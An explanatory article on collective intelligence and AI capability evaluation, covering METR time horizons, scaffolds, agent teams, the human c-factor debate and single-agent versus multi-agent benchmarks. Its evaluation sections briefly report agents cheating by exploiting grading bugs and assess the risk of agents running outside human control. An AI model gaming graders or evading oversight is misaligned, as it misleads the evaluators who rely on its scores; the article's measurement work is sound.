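# Collective intelligence and the measurement of AI capability: scaffolds, agent teams and human-AI groups

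## What a capability evaluation measures, and what else it could measure

Collective intelligence is the ability of a group to solve problems, as distinct from the abilities of its members. Psychologists have argued since the 1960s about whether groups of people do better than their best member. The same question now arises for artificial intelligence (AI), because people run AI systems in teams or work in teams with them. Most tests of AI capability still examine one system at a time.

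Such a test is called a capability evaluation. Developers and regulators use these evaluations to judge whether a system is safe to release, and firms use them to find out whether it can take over a piece of work. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) breaks the test into a task, an "evaluated subject", the conditions in which the subject works (tools, settings, a limit on computing effort), a metric that turns its output into a number, and a baseline to compare the number with. The evaluated subject is whatever the claim of capability is about. It is usually a single AI system, though researchers disagree about whether it should be.

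### From tasks to a decision

In November 2025, METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, published an unusually full account of its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. A model is a trained network that turns input into output, and on its own it writes an answer and stops. METR wanted to know how GPT-5.1-Codex-Max would handle hours of work, so it ran the model inside a scaffold, the software that supplies prompts, tools and memory and calls the model again after every action. A model that runs in such a loop, choosing actions and seeing their results as it works towards a goal, is an agent.

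The agent attempted 170 tasks. Ninety came from the HCAST suite, which covers cybersecurity, AI research and general software engineering, and the rest were demanding AI research problems or very short programming exercises. METR had paid professionals to do most of the tasks, and it defined the length of each of these tasks as the geometric mean of the professionals' successful times. A "two-hour task" therefore takes a skilled person new to the project about two hours, however long the agent needs.

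Before the main run, evaluators try to draw out the model's best performance, a step called elicitation. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, they try the model on a small development set, choose a scaffold that suits it and fix failures unrelated to ability. The choice of scaffold can greatly affect the score. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored less than half as much with OpenAI's own Codex scaffold as with METR's, although METR could not run the two on exactly the same tasks.

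METR allowed 32 million tokens (the units of text that a model reads and writes) per attempt. It had never set a larger budget, and tokens beyond the first five million improved results little. The standard procedure is six independent runs per task. Reviewers then look for runs in which the agent cheated, for instance by exploiting a bug in the grading, and mark those as failures.

To get a single number from all this, METR fits a logistic curve. If *t* is the time a task takes a person, the curve gives the agent's chance of success as

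P(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β)

where β sets how steeply success falls off as tasks get longer, and *h* is the task length at which the chance is one half. That length is the agent's 50% time horizon. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max it came to 2 hours 42 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 75 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes; at 80% reliability the horizon was only about half an hour. The scale is also less even than it looks. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recomputed the horizons of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that a rise from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold.

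METR had to decide whether further development along the same lines could soon become dangerous. It projected the trend six months ahead on aggressive assumptions, which gave a time horizon of 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026. It judged that agents at that level would still be unlikely to speed up AI research tenfold or to keep themselves running outside human control, and called the risk low. METR based this judgment on experience with earlier agents, which rarely did as well in messy real settings as on benchmarks. Some could solve hour-long programming problems but made catastrophic errors when stocking a vending machine. METR therefore treated the benchmark figure as a rough upper bound on real-world capability. It also relied on OpenAI's assurance that it had shared any technique or internal tool known to improve performance drastically.

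By mid-2026 evaluators could no longer rely so heavily on the score. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, a later OpenAI model, the horizon was about 11 hours with cheating runs marked as failures, 71 hours with those runs discarded, and more than 270 hours with them counted as successes. METR considered none of these a robust measurement, and instead used other benchmark results and the long-term trend to conclude that Sol fell short of the "Critical" threshold for self-improvement in OpenAI's safety framework. In the same month METR (2026) tried to get a quick upper bound for Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 by running it on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks, but could not. In the autumn METR (2026) assessed Claude Mythos 5.2 using its own tests, a questionnaire and an interview with a researcher. It judged, with stated uncertainty, that the model was unlikely to be able to fully automate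 AI research.

### The assumption of a single agent

An evaluator who judges a system's safety from its score assumes that the system is a single decision-maker with one goal and one memory, and that the score therefore bounds what it can do in use. This assumption can shape the result even if nobody believes it literally, because it is built into the test setup, in which one loop works through one instruction and keeps one record of what has happened so far.

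Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, formally distinguish a single agent from a system of several. At each step *t* an agent chooses an action α_t = π(h_t), where h_t is the history of its actions and observations and π is its decision rule. An agent that uses tools or criticises its own drafts still counts as a single agent, because all its decisions come from one sequential loop. A system of several agents has several histories, which diverge as the work goes on. It also has a communication topology (who can send messages to whom) and a policy for coordinating the members. A test of one agent has none of these parts, so its score cannot reflect how well they were chosen.

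Even for a single agent, a benchmark score is an unreliable upper bound on ability. Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) argue in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* that benchmarks can both overstate and understate what an agent can do. Developers can optimise for any task precise enough to grade automatically, so scores may exceed real ability. But a capable agent may also fail because it hits a CAPTCHA or a rate limit, or because running it for long enough would be too expensive. Understatement is the more serious error for a safety decision, because an inflated score is still a loose upper bound, while a score that is too low is not an upper bound at all.

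The token budget alone can change an agent's score. *More compute, more capability*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that raising the budget on its cybersecurity tasks from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens per task lifted the best models' 80% horizon from roughly 2 hours to 14. If an agent's score is still climbing when its tokens run out, the reported number is a lower bound. Extra tokens help most where an agent can check its own work, and on a health benchmark every model levelled off within its usual budget. Capping tokens was a reasonable saving for a long time. AISI notes that many models used to plateau early, and that larger budgets began to make a substantial difference on cyber tasks only in late 2025.

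One response is to state the conditions with the claim. AISI reports, roughly, that Claude Sonnet 4.5, given 2.5 million tokens per task in AISI's own set-up, should complete four in five cyber tasks that take an expert 16 minutes, if they resemble the tasks in the suite. With those conditions the claim is defensible, but it sets no bound on performance outside the set-up, so a regulator who wants to know what happens after release would need some further argument.

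The choice of tasks also affects what an evaluation measures. METR requires each task to be a coherent piece of work that can't be trivially split into independent parts. Under this definition, a thousand one-hour mathematics problems count as a one-hour task done a thousand times. This makes sense for measuring how large a coherent piece of work one agent can manage, but it excludes the sort of work in which many agents would have the clearest advantage. A time horizon therefore provides little information about how much a thousand copies could finish in a day.

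### Five candidates for the test

The smallest system an evaluator could test is the model alone, without tools or surrounding software, as question-and-answer exams do. These exams are cheap to run and easy to repeat, but they leave out nearly everything that a user's software adds.

The next unit in size is the scaffolded agent, which METR tests. Its score measures the model and scaffold together, as the Codex result shows, and changing the scaffold can change the score even when the model stays the same.

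An agent team consists of several agents that work on a shared task and can exchange messages or files. Kim and colleagues distinguish systems with a central coordinator, systems in which agents communicate as equals, and hybrids of the two. They also include a limiting case in which agents work separately and the system only combines their outputs. It can be hard to tell from outside whether a product is running a single agent or a team, because a setting can switch it between the two. Research & Development World reported that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 88.8 on one benchmark as a single model and 91.9 in an "ultra mode" that assigns parts of the work to subagents.

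A human-AI team is one or more people and one or more AI systems producing a joint result. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) is a pilot test of such teams. METR randomly assigned participants to one of two Anthropic models, Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6, and gave them eight hours of active working time to speed up a fine-tuning script (a program that trains a model further). People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the level that people with Opus 4.6 reached in eight. These results measure what the people and the model did together, not what either can do alone. Carro and colleagues classify studies with human subjects as "impact evaluations" rather than capability evaluations. In an impact evaluation, the AI's help is an intervention and the researcher measures its effect. This classification rules out, by definition, treating a person and an AI together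 as a subject with capabilities.

Tests meant to measure an agent can also include human help. Kapoor and colleagues had an agent build a simple iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store. The agent succeeded, with one avoidable human intervention after it lost track of where it had stored some credentials. They allow such help because it gets the agent past obstacles unrelated to the ability being tested, but they acknowledge that it makes the agent's achievement harder to separate from the helper's.

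The largest candidate is an agent population, in which many agents interact but no one designed them as one system. An example would be purchasing agents from different firms that bargain with one another. A population has no owner who could submit it for testing before release. Its members may have opposing goals, so there may be no shared task to score, and an evaluator would first have to define success and failure for the population.

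A larger unit won't necessarily do better than the smaller ones inside it, because adding members brings more ability but also more ways to waste it.

### How to score a group

Psychologists use the term "process loss" for the share of a group's potential that it fails to realise because its members coordinate or communicate badly. Kim and colleagues describe a similar loss in AI teams as a "coordination tax". A single agent has its entire history available, while team members must compress what they know into messages, which leaves some of it out.

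We can measure the loss only against a potential, and that potential depends on the baseline. Suppose three agents, A, B and C, each take the same ten-question test alone.

| | Questions solved | Score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1–6 | 6 |
| B | 4–8 | 5 |
| C | 1, 2, 9 | 3 |
| Mean of the three | | 4.7 |
| Majority vote | 1, 2, 4, 5, 6 | 5 |
| Best member | 1–6 | 6 |
| Any member | 1–9 | 9 |

A majority vote does better than the average member but worse than A, so sending every question to A would have worked better. The vote gets question 3 wrong because only A answers it correctly. It doesn't make up for this on questions 7, 8 and 9, which A gets wrong, because the one member who knows the answer is outvoted each time. Voting does much better under other conditions.

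A's score of 6 is the best-member baseline. A group that at least equals it shows strong synergy, though some studies reserve the term for groups that do strictly better. The any-member baseline is 9, the number of questions that at least one member solves alone. Psychologists call it "truth wins", because a group would reach it if its members always accepted a correct answer once somebody proposed it. Some AI papers call it a routing oracle, after an imaginary dispatcher who always knows which member to ask. The vote has a process loss of four questions relative to this baseline.

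If the three agents then confer and solve eight of the first nine questions, they beat their best member by two, which may be a useful gain. But at least one member could already answer each of those eight questions. The discussion added selection, meaning that the group recognised which member was right. To do something that no member could do alone, the group would have to solve question 10.

Luck can inflate the any-member baseline. If failures are independent, three agents that each have a 30% chance of solving a problem will produce at least one solution about 66% of the time (1 − 0.7³), and so will one such agent that tries three times. METR once calculated this kind of baseline for a hypothetical "composite" agent that matched the best agent's performance on each task in the suite. The composite's horizon was about 10 hours, against 2 hours 42 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max alone. METR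 warned that the figure was biased upwards because it had picked the luckiest agent on each task after seeing the results, and did not believe that anyone could build an agent near that level with one attempt per task.

For the same reason, question 10 is weaker evidence than it seems. A, B and C each failed it once on their own budgets, while the group used at least three agents' worth of tokens, and more if the discussion was long. A fair comparison needs an equal-budget baseline, which is the score of one agent given the same total compute as the whole group. A could use that budget in either of the ways AISI describes, making one long attempt with room to find and fix mistakes or several short ones. The short attempts help only if something can pick out the correct answer, and the group has the same problem. If A solves question 10 with the larger budget, the group's success came from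 using more compute.

Kim and colleagues compared single agents with teams of agents across 260 configurations, matching tools, prompts and computing budgets. The teams' results ranged from 80.8% better than a single agent's, on financial analysis that divides naturally into parts, to 70% worse, on planning in which each step depends on the one before. Because the results vary so widely, the average effect of adding agents is of little use to an evaluator assessing a particular system.

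Researchers hold five main views on what to measure. Some think that a group, like a person, has a general ability of its own that tests can detect. Others think evaluations should measure one strong agent given the whole budget. Many evaluators think a model's capability has no meaning apart from the tools and scaffold it works with. Those who study AI in the workplace think evaluations should measure people and AI working together. Some safety researchers think general capability may first appear in a population of agents, none of which has it alone.

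## The view that groups have an intelligence of their own

The oldest mathematical argument for this view is about voting. In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, showed that a majority can be more reliable than any of the people in it. His jury theorem assumes that a group has to choose between two answers, that each member picks the correct one with probability *p*, and that members make their mistakes independently. For an odd number of members *n*, the majority is right with probability

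P = Σ C(*n*, *k*) *p*^*k* (1 − *p*)^(*n* − *k*), summed over every *k* greater than *n*/2

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to pick *k* members out of *n*. Suppose each member is right 60% of the time. In a group of three, all three are right with probability 0.216 and exactly two with probability 0.432, so the majority is right about 65% of the time. With 11 members the figure is 75%, and with 101 it is about 98%. The arithmetic also works in reverse. If each member is right only 40% of the time, a majority of 101 is right about 2% of the time.

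A group can outscore its average member even if the members never talk to each other. In *g versus c*, Rowe, Hattie and Hester (2021) describe an experiment in which Kosinski and colleagues gave people a multiple-choice intelligence test, then formed groups on paper and used the most common answer to each question as the group's answer. The participants had an average IQ of 122, while groups of 12 scored the equivalent of 145. Scores kept rising as the groups grew from two members to twenty.

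### When members make the same mistakes

Independence does most of the work in Condorcet's theorem, and real groups rarely have it. Let *r* be the correlation between any two members' errors. The share of members who vote correctly then varies from question to question as much as it would in a smaller group of independent members, whose size is

effective number = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

With *r* = 0 this is simply *n*, and with *r* = 1 it is one, however many members vote.

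| Members | Majority correct if errors are independent (*p* = 0.6) | Effective number if *r* = 0.2 | Effective number if *r* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 65% | 2.1 | 1.5 |
| 11 | 75% | 3.7 | 1.8 |
| 101 | 98% | 4.8 | 2.0 |

As the group grows, the effective number approaches a limit of 1/*r*. At a correlation of 0.2, 101 members are equivalent to about five independent ones, and five independent members reach only 68%.

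Copies of one model have the same training, and their answers differ only because a model usually picks its words partly at random. Suppose a model gets half of a set of two-option questions right 90% of the time and the other half right 30% of the time. Its average is 60%, as in Condorcet's example, and the correlation between two copies' errors is 0.375. A vote of 101 copies gets almost every question in the easier half right and almost every question in the harder half wrong, so it scores about 50%, worse than a single copy. Voting removes random slips, but it also removes the lucky successes on questions where the model leans towards the wrong answer. The effective number, about 2.6 here, measures how little the extra copies add, but not whether the vote will help.

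Using different models should reduce the problem if they have different weaknesses. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models which got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although 98.4% of the questions were answered correctly by at least one model. Lucky guesses probably account for some of that 98.4%.

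The 87% is a different quantity from *r*, which measures whether models fail on the same questions. When questions have several options, it also matters whether the models choose the same wrong answer. If their wrong answers are scattered, the correct answer can win with less than half the votes.

Choosing better models may not help much. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) also measured how often two models agree when both are wrong. It found substantially more agreement among accurate models and among models that share a developer or a base architecture. Some of this may occur because a wrong option that is nearly right attracts the better models. Flawed questions are another source of agreement. In *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024), all 37 models tested failed the same 160 of more than 12,000 questions. If models chose randomly among the wrong options, about 23% of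 them would pick the most popular one. On seven questions at least 36 of the 37 agreed, which the paper attributes to errors in the test itself. Measured agreement therefore somewhat overstates how far models share misconceptions, though the Colombian vote shows that shared errors can cause problems in practice.

### The c factor

A vote pools judgments that people have already made. *AI-enhanced collective intelligence* distinguishes this "wisdom of crowds" from what a group achieves when its members interact. The main evidence that groups have an intelligence of their own comes from interacting groups.

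That evidence comes from a method first used to study individuals. In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman documented that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. Factor analysis is a statistical technique for finding a few unobserved quantities that could account for such correlations. With individual intelligence tests, the first factor typically accounts for 30–50% of the variance in scores and the later ones for much less. Psychologists call this first factor *g*, for general intelligence. In *Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups* (2010), Woolley, Chabris and colleagues asked whether groups have an equivalent, which they called *c*.

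The researchers ran two studies with 699 people. In the first, 40 groups of three worked together for up to five hours. Each member took an intelligence test, and then each group brainstormed, solved visual puzzles, made a moral judgment, planned a shopping trip and typed a text together. Finally, each group played checkers against a computer. The researchers kept the checkers game out of the factor analysis to see whether *c* predicted how well the groups played.

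Scores on the five tasks had an average correlation of 0.28 with one another. The first factor accounted for 43% of the variance and the next for 18%. A group's *c* score had a correlation of 0.52 with its performance at checkers, while its members' average intelligence had a correlation of only 0.18, which was not statistically significant.

The 43% and the 0.28 are nearly the same finding, though the 43% sounds more impressive. If every pair of *k* tasks correlates at *r*, the first factor accounts for (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)/*k* of the total variance. For five tasks at 0.28 that comes to 42%, while five unrelated tasks would give about 20% in a large sample. Squaring 0.28 shows the size of the effect more intuitively, since it means that a group's score on one task accounts for about 8% of the variance between groups on another.

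The second study used 152 groups of two to five people and gave a very similar result. The first factor explained 44% of the variance and the second explained 20%. This time the held-out task was to design a building under constraints. Sixty-three people also did this task alone, and their intelligence predicted their results (*r* = 0.33). For groups, the members' average intelligence did not significantly predict the result (*r* = 0.18), but *c* did.

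Woolley and colleagues then looked for whatever made some groups score higher on *c* than others. Cohesion, motivation and satisfaction did not predict it. These are the correlations for the measures that did:

| Measure | Correlation with *c* |
|---|---|
| Average intelligence of members | 0.15 |
| Intelligence of the highest-scoring member | 0.19 |
| Average social sensitivity | 0.26 |
| Proportion of women | 0.23 |
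| Variance in number of speaking turns | −0.41 |

They measured social sensitivity with Reading the Mind in the Eyes, a test in which people judge what someone is feeling from a photograph of the eyes. Women scored higher on it, which largely accounted for the correlation between *c* and the proportion of women. Groups in which a few people did most of the talking had lower *c*, though the figure for speaking turns comes only from the groups that wore recording badges.

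The table only weakly supports the claim, common in popular accounts of this study, that social sensitivity matters more to a group than intelligence does. With fewer than 200 groups, chance alone could easily produce the gap between 0.26 and 0.15. The stronger result is that *c* predicted performance on the held-out tasks, while members' intelligence, at least as Woolley and colleagues measured it, predicted it poorly.

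In a later and much larger analysis, *Quantifying collective intelligence in human groups*, Riedl, Kim and colleagues (2021) pooled 22 studies covering 5,279 people in 1,356 groups and found strong support for a general factor. According to Rowe, Hattie and Munro (2024), in *High-performing teams*, the average correlation between tasks was 0.27 and the factor accounted for 44% of the variance, almost exactly as in 2010. Group process, meaning how members worked together, was the best predictor of *c*, ahead of individual skill and the group's composition. Carnegie Mellon University's *Collective Intelligence Can Be Predicted and Quantified, New Study Finds* (2021) reports that group process was about twice as important as individual skill.

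"Process" here covers how much effort members make, how they divide and order the work, and whether work goes to the members who are best at it. Riedl and colleagues measured these from the groups' behaviour on the tasks, so we should expect them to track the scores fairly closely. Only about half of the 22 studies had been published, and all came from the same research programme, so the analysis adds many more groups but little independent confirmation.

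### Does the factor exist, and is it just IQ?

Crede and Howardson (2017), in *The Structure of Group Task Performance*, re-examined six samples from earlier studies and concluded that the evidence for *c* was weak, mainly because the factor explained little of the variance on many individual tasks. According to figures that Rowe and colleagues compiled in 2021, the factor accounted for about 56% of the variance on a word-completion task in the second of the 2010 studies, but only 5% on planning a shopping trip and 1% on moral reasoning. The average across all ten tasks was 22%. A group's *c* score therefore barely predicted its performance on the moral reasoning task, although *c* is supposed to be general.

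Crede and Howardson also thought that two artifacts had inflated even these modest correlations. Groups that made little effort throughout the session would score lower on all the tasks, and groups with more able members would tend to score higher on all of them, because each person's ability affects every task the group does. Either artifact would produce a common factor even if groups had no ability of their own.

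*Measuring Collective Intelligence in Groups* (Woolley, Kim and Malone, 2018), a reply, disputes this reading of the task correlations. It argues that the data don't support the claim of artifacts, but agrees that the measures need improvement. Rowe and colleagues are also sceptical of *c*, but they report evidence in its favour. When 85 people took a standard intelligence test, its general factor accounted for an average of 30% of the variance on each part, the same as the average for *c* across eight sets of data. A threshold for this percentage that ruled out *c* would therefore also rule out *g* in that sample.

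The replication record is more worrying. Rowe and colleagues found 19 samples from 14 studies, of which seven came from researchers unconnected with Woolley. Woolley and her co-authors reproduced the factor in every attempt, but all the independent attempts failed at least partly. Some of the failures have plausible explanations. For example, Barlow and Dennis found no general factor in groups that communicated by computer, but their battery had only three tasks. In *Reading the Mind in the Eyes or Reading between the Lines?*, Woolley's team used a longer battery and found that the first factor accounted for 49% of the variance in face-to-face groups and 41% in text-only groups.

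Bates and Gupta made a different objection in *Smart groups of smart people* (2017). They accepted that groups have a common factor, but argued that it is the members' own intelligence. In three studies with 312 people, individual IQ accounted for about 80% of the differences in group IQ, and for effectively all of them in a statistical model combining two of the studies. The proportion of women, turn-taking and social sensitivity did not significantly predict group IQ.

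One team found a correlation of 0.15, or about 2% of the variance, and another found 80%. Part of this surprising gap is statistical. Bates and Gupta used a model that separates the common factor from the noise in individual tasks, whereas a simple correlation includes the noise and comes out lower. The choice of tasks probably matters too, because Bates and Gupta's groups worked on puzzles like those in intelligence tests, such as matrices and missing letters. Woolley's main reply to them, in the OECD overview *Assessing collective intelligence in human groups*, is that studies finding a large role for individual ability have tended to use too many tasks that depend on individual skill.

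A test battery made up of puzzles will mostly measure how clever the members are, while one that includes joint typing and negotiation will leave more room for coordination. Neither battery is obviously the right one. The argument is then about which tasks should count as tests of intelligence, and more data of the same kind can't settle that.

Both sides also look more certain than their small samples justify. A study of 40 groups, the size of the first 2010 study and of two of Bates and Gupta's, has roughly an even chance of detecting a correlation of 0.3. Bates and Gupta's failure to find an effect of turn-taking is therefore weak evidence that there is none. In the first 2010 study, the researchers reported that the correlation of 0.27 between the best member's intelligence and *c* was not significant, which is also weak evidence that the two are unrelated.

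An evaluator may care more about prediction than about the structure of the factor. Rowe and colleagues pooled results from 857 groups and found that *c* had a correlation of 0.26 with performance on later, separate tasks (95% confidence interval 0.10 to 0.40). The correlation for members' average IQ was only 0.06, but that figure comes from just five samples. Three earlier meta-analyses of group performance, which covered a much wider literature, found a correlation of 0.28 with average IQ. By that estimate, a test of the whole group predicts performance about as well as its members' average IQ does, which is far from what the 2010 study suggested.

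Even some of its proponents no longer describe *c* as one undivided ability. In *The Structure of Collective Intelligence*, Kommol, Riedl and Woolley (2025) reanalysed data from 22 studies, with the same totals as the 2021 analysis. The best-fitting model was hierarchical, with three factors they call collective memory, attention and reasoning. Rowe and colleagues (2024) tested 29 groups of students and found two factors, roughly acquired knowledge and reasoning about new problems. In *A recipe for dyadic collective intelligence for well-structured tasks*, Blanchard, Aidman and colleagues (2025) describe a review by Graf-Drasch and colleagues that found a single factor only for well-structured tasks, which have a clear route to one correct answer. Groups that do well on one task tend to do somewhat better on others (163 of the 171 correlations that Rowe and colleagues collected in 2021 were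 positive), but it is much less clear whether one ability explains this.

### Distributed cognition

A group could have an ability of its own without having a general one. The anthropologist Edwin Hutchins made the best-known case for this in *Cognition in the Wild* (1995), a study of how a US Navy crew worked out their ship's position near land.

Two sailors, one on each side of the ship, sight landmarks through a telescopic instrument and read their bearings. They telephone the bearings to a recorder, who logs them. A plotter sets each bearing on a protractor and draws a line on the chart through the landmark. The ship must be somewhere on that line, so three lines should cross at its position. In practice they form a small triangle, and a large one is a sign that somebody has made an error. The plotter then projects where the ship will be when the crew next takes bearings and chooses the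 landmarks to sight from there. Near land the crew may repeat the cycle every three minutes.

Nobody in this chain performs the whole computation. The sailors taking bearings don't need to know where the ship is, and the plotter never sees the landmarks through the instrument. Much of the mathematics is built into the equipment and the routine. For example, a ship that covers 1,500 yards in three minutes is moving at 15 knots, so a plotter who works at three-minute intervals can get the speed by dropping two zeros from the number of yards, without converting the units.

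Hutchins calls this distributed cognition. He treats the crew, chart, instruments and procedures as one system that computes a position, and asks what information passes between its parts and in what form. We would learn something about the plotter from a written exam, but not much about whether the ship will run aground.

For example, when the gyrocompass failed as the ship was entering harbour, the crew had to correct every bearing by hand, adding several terms that the instrument had previously handled. At first they divided the sums differently from one bearing to the next. Over several dozen bearings they settled into a stable and efficient division of labour. No one had planned it, and it developed as the members adjusted to what their neighbours handed them.

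This claim differs from the one about *c*. Hutchins gives no reason to think that a crew that navigates well would also be good at brainstorming or negotiation. His evidence is a close description of particular crews, with no comparison group, so it can show how a competence is spread over a system but not how much each part contributes to the result. He also didn't think more communication always helps. In his computer simulations of groups interpreting ambiguous evidence, members who influenced each other strongly from the start tended to converge on one reading and keep it, even when the evidence favoured another. Condorcet's problem of shared error can therefore arise even in a group whose members began with different views.

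### What this would mean for testing AI

People who take this view conclude that evaluators can't infer what a team of agents can do from its members' individual scores. They think evaluators must test the team itself, on tasks that vary in the coordination they require.

Woolley's overview describes how such a battery works for people. The battery has four types of task, in which a group generates ideas, chooses an answer, negotiates between conflicting interests or carries out a coordinated action. The tasks also vary in how much members depend on each other. In the easiest, members work separately and pool their results. In others, they pass work down a line. In the hardest, everyone's contribution affects everyone else's, as when several people fill in one Sudoku grid that has more than one solution. In one negotiation task, each member picks a number without consulting the others, and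 the payoff depends on that number and the lowest number anyone picked. A high number pays well only if everyone picks a high number, so this task can't be used to test a single agent.

As in the 2010 design, an evaluator could also keep one complex task out of the battery and check whether the group's score predicts its performance on that task. Otherwise the evaluator has only shown that the team can do the tasks in the test.

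Woolley also proposes measuring an AI system by whether it improves how a group of people uses its members' skills, divides work and applies effort over a range of tasks. There is some evidence that fairly simple software can do this. Glikson and colleagues found that showing members how much effort each was making raised a group's collective intelligence, especially where members were low in conscientiousness. Under this proposal, an AI that scores modestly on its own could still count as highly capable because of its effect on the group.

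It is uncertain how much of the human evidence applies to AI, whether or not researchers find a c factor among agents. People in a group have different educations and experiences, while copies of one model have the same training and make many of the same errors. Findings about what people gain by talking to each other may depend on their different backgrounds.

The social predictors are also hard to apply to AI teams. Agents have no eyes for their teammates to read, and Blanchard and colleagues note that the eyes test is a questionable measure even for people, because it partly tests vocabulary and many participants score near the top. Agents can take turns, but in many AI teams the scaffold decides who speaks and when. Equal turns in a human group may be a sign that members listen to each other, but a programmer can impose equal turns on agents that ignore everything the others write. Communicating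 in text is less of an obstacle if the result for text-only groups is right, but Woolley's team and Barlow and Dennis disagree on this, among other points.

A score for a human group is useful because the group will be much the same next month. But a developer can replace the model behind every agent in an AI team overnight, or change which agents report to which, and it's unclear whether the old score would still apply.

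The biggest difference between the human groups studied and AI teams may be how much their members vary in ability. Correlations depend on this variation, and the human studies mostly compared groups drawn from fairly similar populations, such as students at one university. When average ability differs little between groups, differences in how people work together can account for more of the variation in performance. AI models vary widely in ability, and a developer can put a weak one and a very strong one on the same team. Across such teams, the members' own ability could easily outweigh the effect of how they work together, even if everything Woolley and colleagues found about people is true.

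## The view that one strong agent is the right thing to measure

People who hold this view see a team of agents mainly as a way to use more computation on a problem. If they are right, an evaluator can learn just as much by giving the same computation to one agent, which is easier to test. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) expressed an everyday version of this view when he wrote that he had been sceptical of agent teams because he could "usually get something useful done with a single, carefully-crafted prompt".

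He changed his mind in June 2025, after reading Anthropic's *How we built our multi agent research system*, which describes a team of agents that does research on the web. But *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Tran and Kiela, 2026) cites the same account as evidence that extra computation explains much of teams' apparent advantage.

People who hold this view also expect teams to add less as models improve, because one agent will be able to handle longer and messier work by itself. For both reasons, they would use the whole budget on one strong agent, and would suspect that any team with a higher score got it only by using more tokens.

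### What a message can carry

Tran and Kiela, of Stanford University, give a mathematical reason to expect one agent to do at least as well as a team. Let *Y* be the correct answer to a question and *C* the single agent's context, meaning everything it can read, including its own reasoning so far. In a team, some members rely on messages *M* that another member wrote after reading *C*. The messages are a function of the context, *M* = g(*C*), possibly with randomness.

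Mutual information, written I(*Y*; *C*), is the number of bits by which knowing *C* reduces uncertainty about *Y*. By a standard theorem called the data processing inequality, no way of processing *C* can add to what it reveals about *Y*:

I(*Y*; *M*) ≤ I(*Y*; *C*)

Suppose a question has four equally likely answers, so the uncertainty is two bits. If the context rules out three of them, it carries both bits. A summary that leaves two answers open carries one bit, and a reader who has only the summary has to guess between them.

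Tran and Kiela get from information to error rates by arguing that a single agent could imitate the team. An agent that sees *C* could write the message the team would have written, then use it as the team's last member would have. It would then be right exactly as often as the team. Because it could also use *C* in better ways, if there are any, its lowest achievable error rate is no higher than the team's.

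The premises of this conclusion are that the agent and the team have the same budget for reasoning and that the agent makes ideal use of its context.

The proof compares the best possible decision rules, however much computation they need, so it does not account for the budget. The budget matters because a message can save work without adding information. The number 8,051 determines its prime factors, 83 and 97, so a message that gives the factor 83 adds no information in the technical sense. But if the number were hundreds of digits long, such a message could make an infeasible factorization easy. The inequality alone therefore can't establish that one agent does better than a team on a fixed budget. The imitation argument comes closer, because an agent that played each member's part in turn would write about as many tokens as the team. But it would have to keep all of them in one context,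 and it would take longer than members who worked at the same time.

Real models also use their context imperfectly. They overlook details in long inputs, especially in the middle, and irrelevant material distracts them. Tran and Kiela represent this by replacing *C* with a damaged version, *C̃*. The theorem guarantees that *M* carries no more information than *C*, but it doesn't rule out *M* carrying more than *C̃*. A team whose members each read a short part carefully could preserve more information than one agent that reads the whole badly.

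The argument also stops applying when team members gather new information. If one of them searches the web, runs a program or opens a file that the single agent never saw, its message depends on something outside *C*. The same is true if the member is a different model that learned different facts in training. A defender of the single agent can reply that the agent should have the same tools and read everything the team read, so that *C* includes the new material and the inequality applies again. This reply works as long as one agent has time to collect the material and room to hold it, and much of the disagreement is about how often one agent does.

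*Why one AI is better than four* (Azhar and Warren, 2026) describes an Anthropic test in which four agents start with different parts of the evidence and have to agree on a decision. The evidence they all share points to the wrong option, and only one or a few of them hold the facts that point to the right one. A single agent with all the evidence almost always chose the right option, but teams from most model families chose it in 17% to 36% of runs. Teams of Claude Mythos 5 were right about 85% of the time. The low scores are strong evidence that messages between agents lose information in practice, but the facts in this test were few enough for one agent to read them all.

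### One agent against five kinds of team

Tran and Kiela tested their argument on multi-hop questions, in which the answer to one part supplies a clue to the next. They took the questions from two datasets, FRAMES and MuSiQue, and kept only the four-step questions from MuSiQue. The four models were Qwen3-30B, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and a 70-billion-parameter model derived from DeepSeek-R1. They limited each system's thinking tokens, which it uses for intermediate reasoning before it answers, and tested six limits from 100 to 10,000. A team had to share its limit among its members.

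They compared a single agent with these team designs:

- **Sequential:** a planner splits the question into ordered steps, workers solve them one after another, and a final agent combines the results.
- **Parallel subtasks:** workers solve separate parts of the question at the same time.
- **Roles:** two solvers attempt the question, while a third member collects facts and a fourth looks for pitfalls.
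- **Debate:** two agents answer independently and then criticise each other.
- **Ensemble:** several agents answer independently and a judge picks one answer.

Averaged over the four models and two datasets, the percentages of correct answers at three of the limits were as follows.

| System | 100 tokens | 1,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 29.0 | 41.8 | 42.6 |
| Sequential | 36.4 | 37.9 | 38.7 |
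| Parallel subtasks | 32.2 | 36.9 | 39.9 |
| Roles | 36.3 | 38.1 | 42.3 |
| Debate | 37.0 | 38.8 | 42.0 |
| Ensemble | 28.0 | 33.3 | 42.0 |

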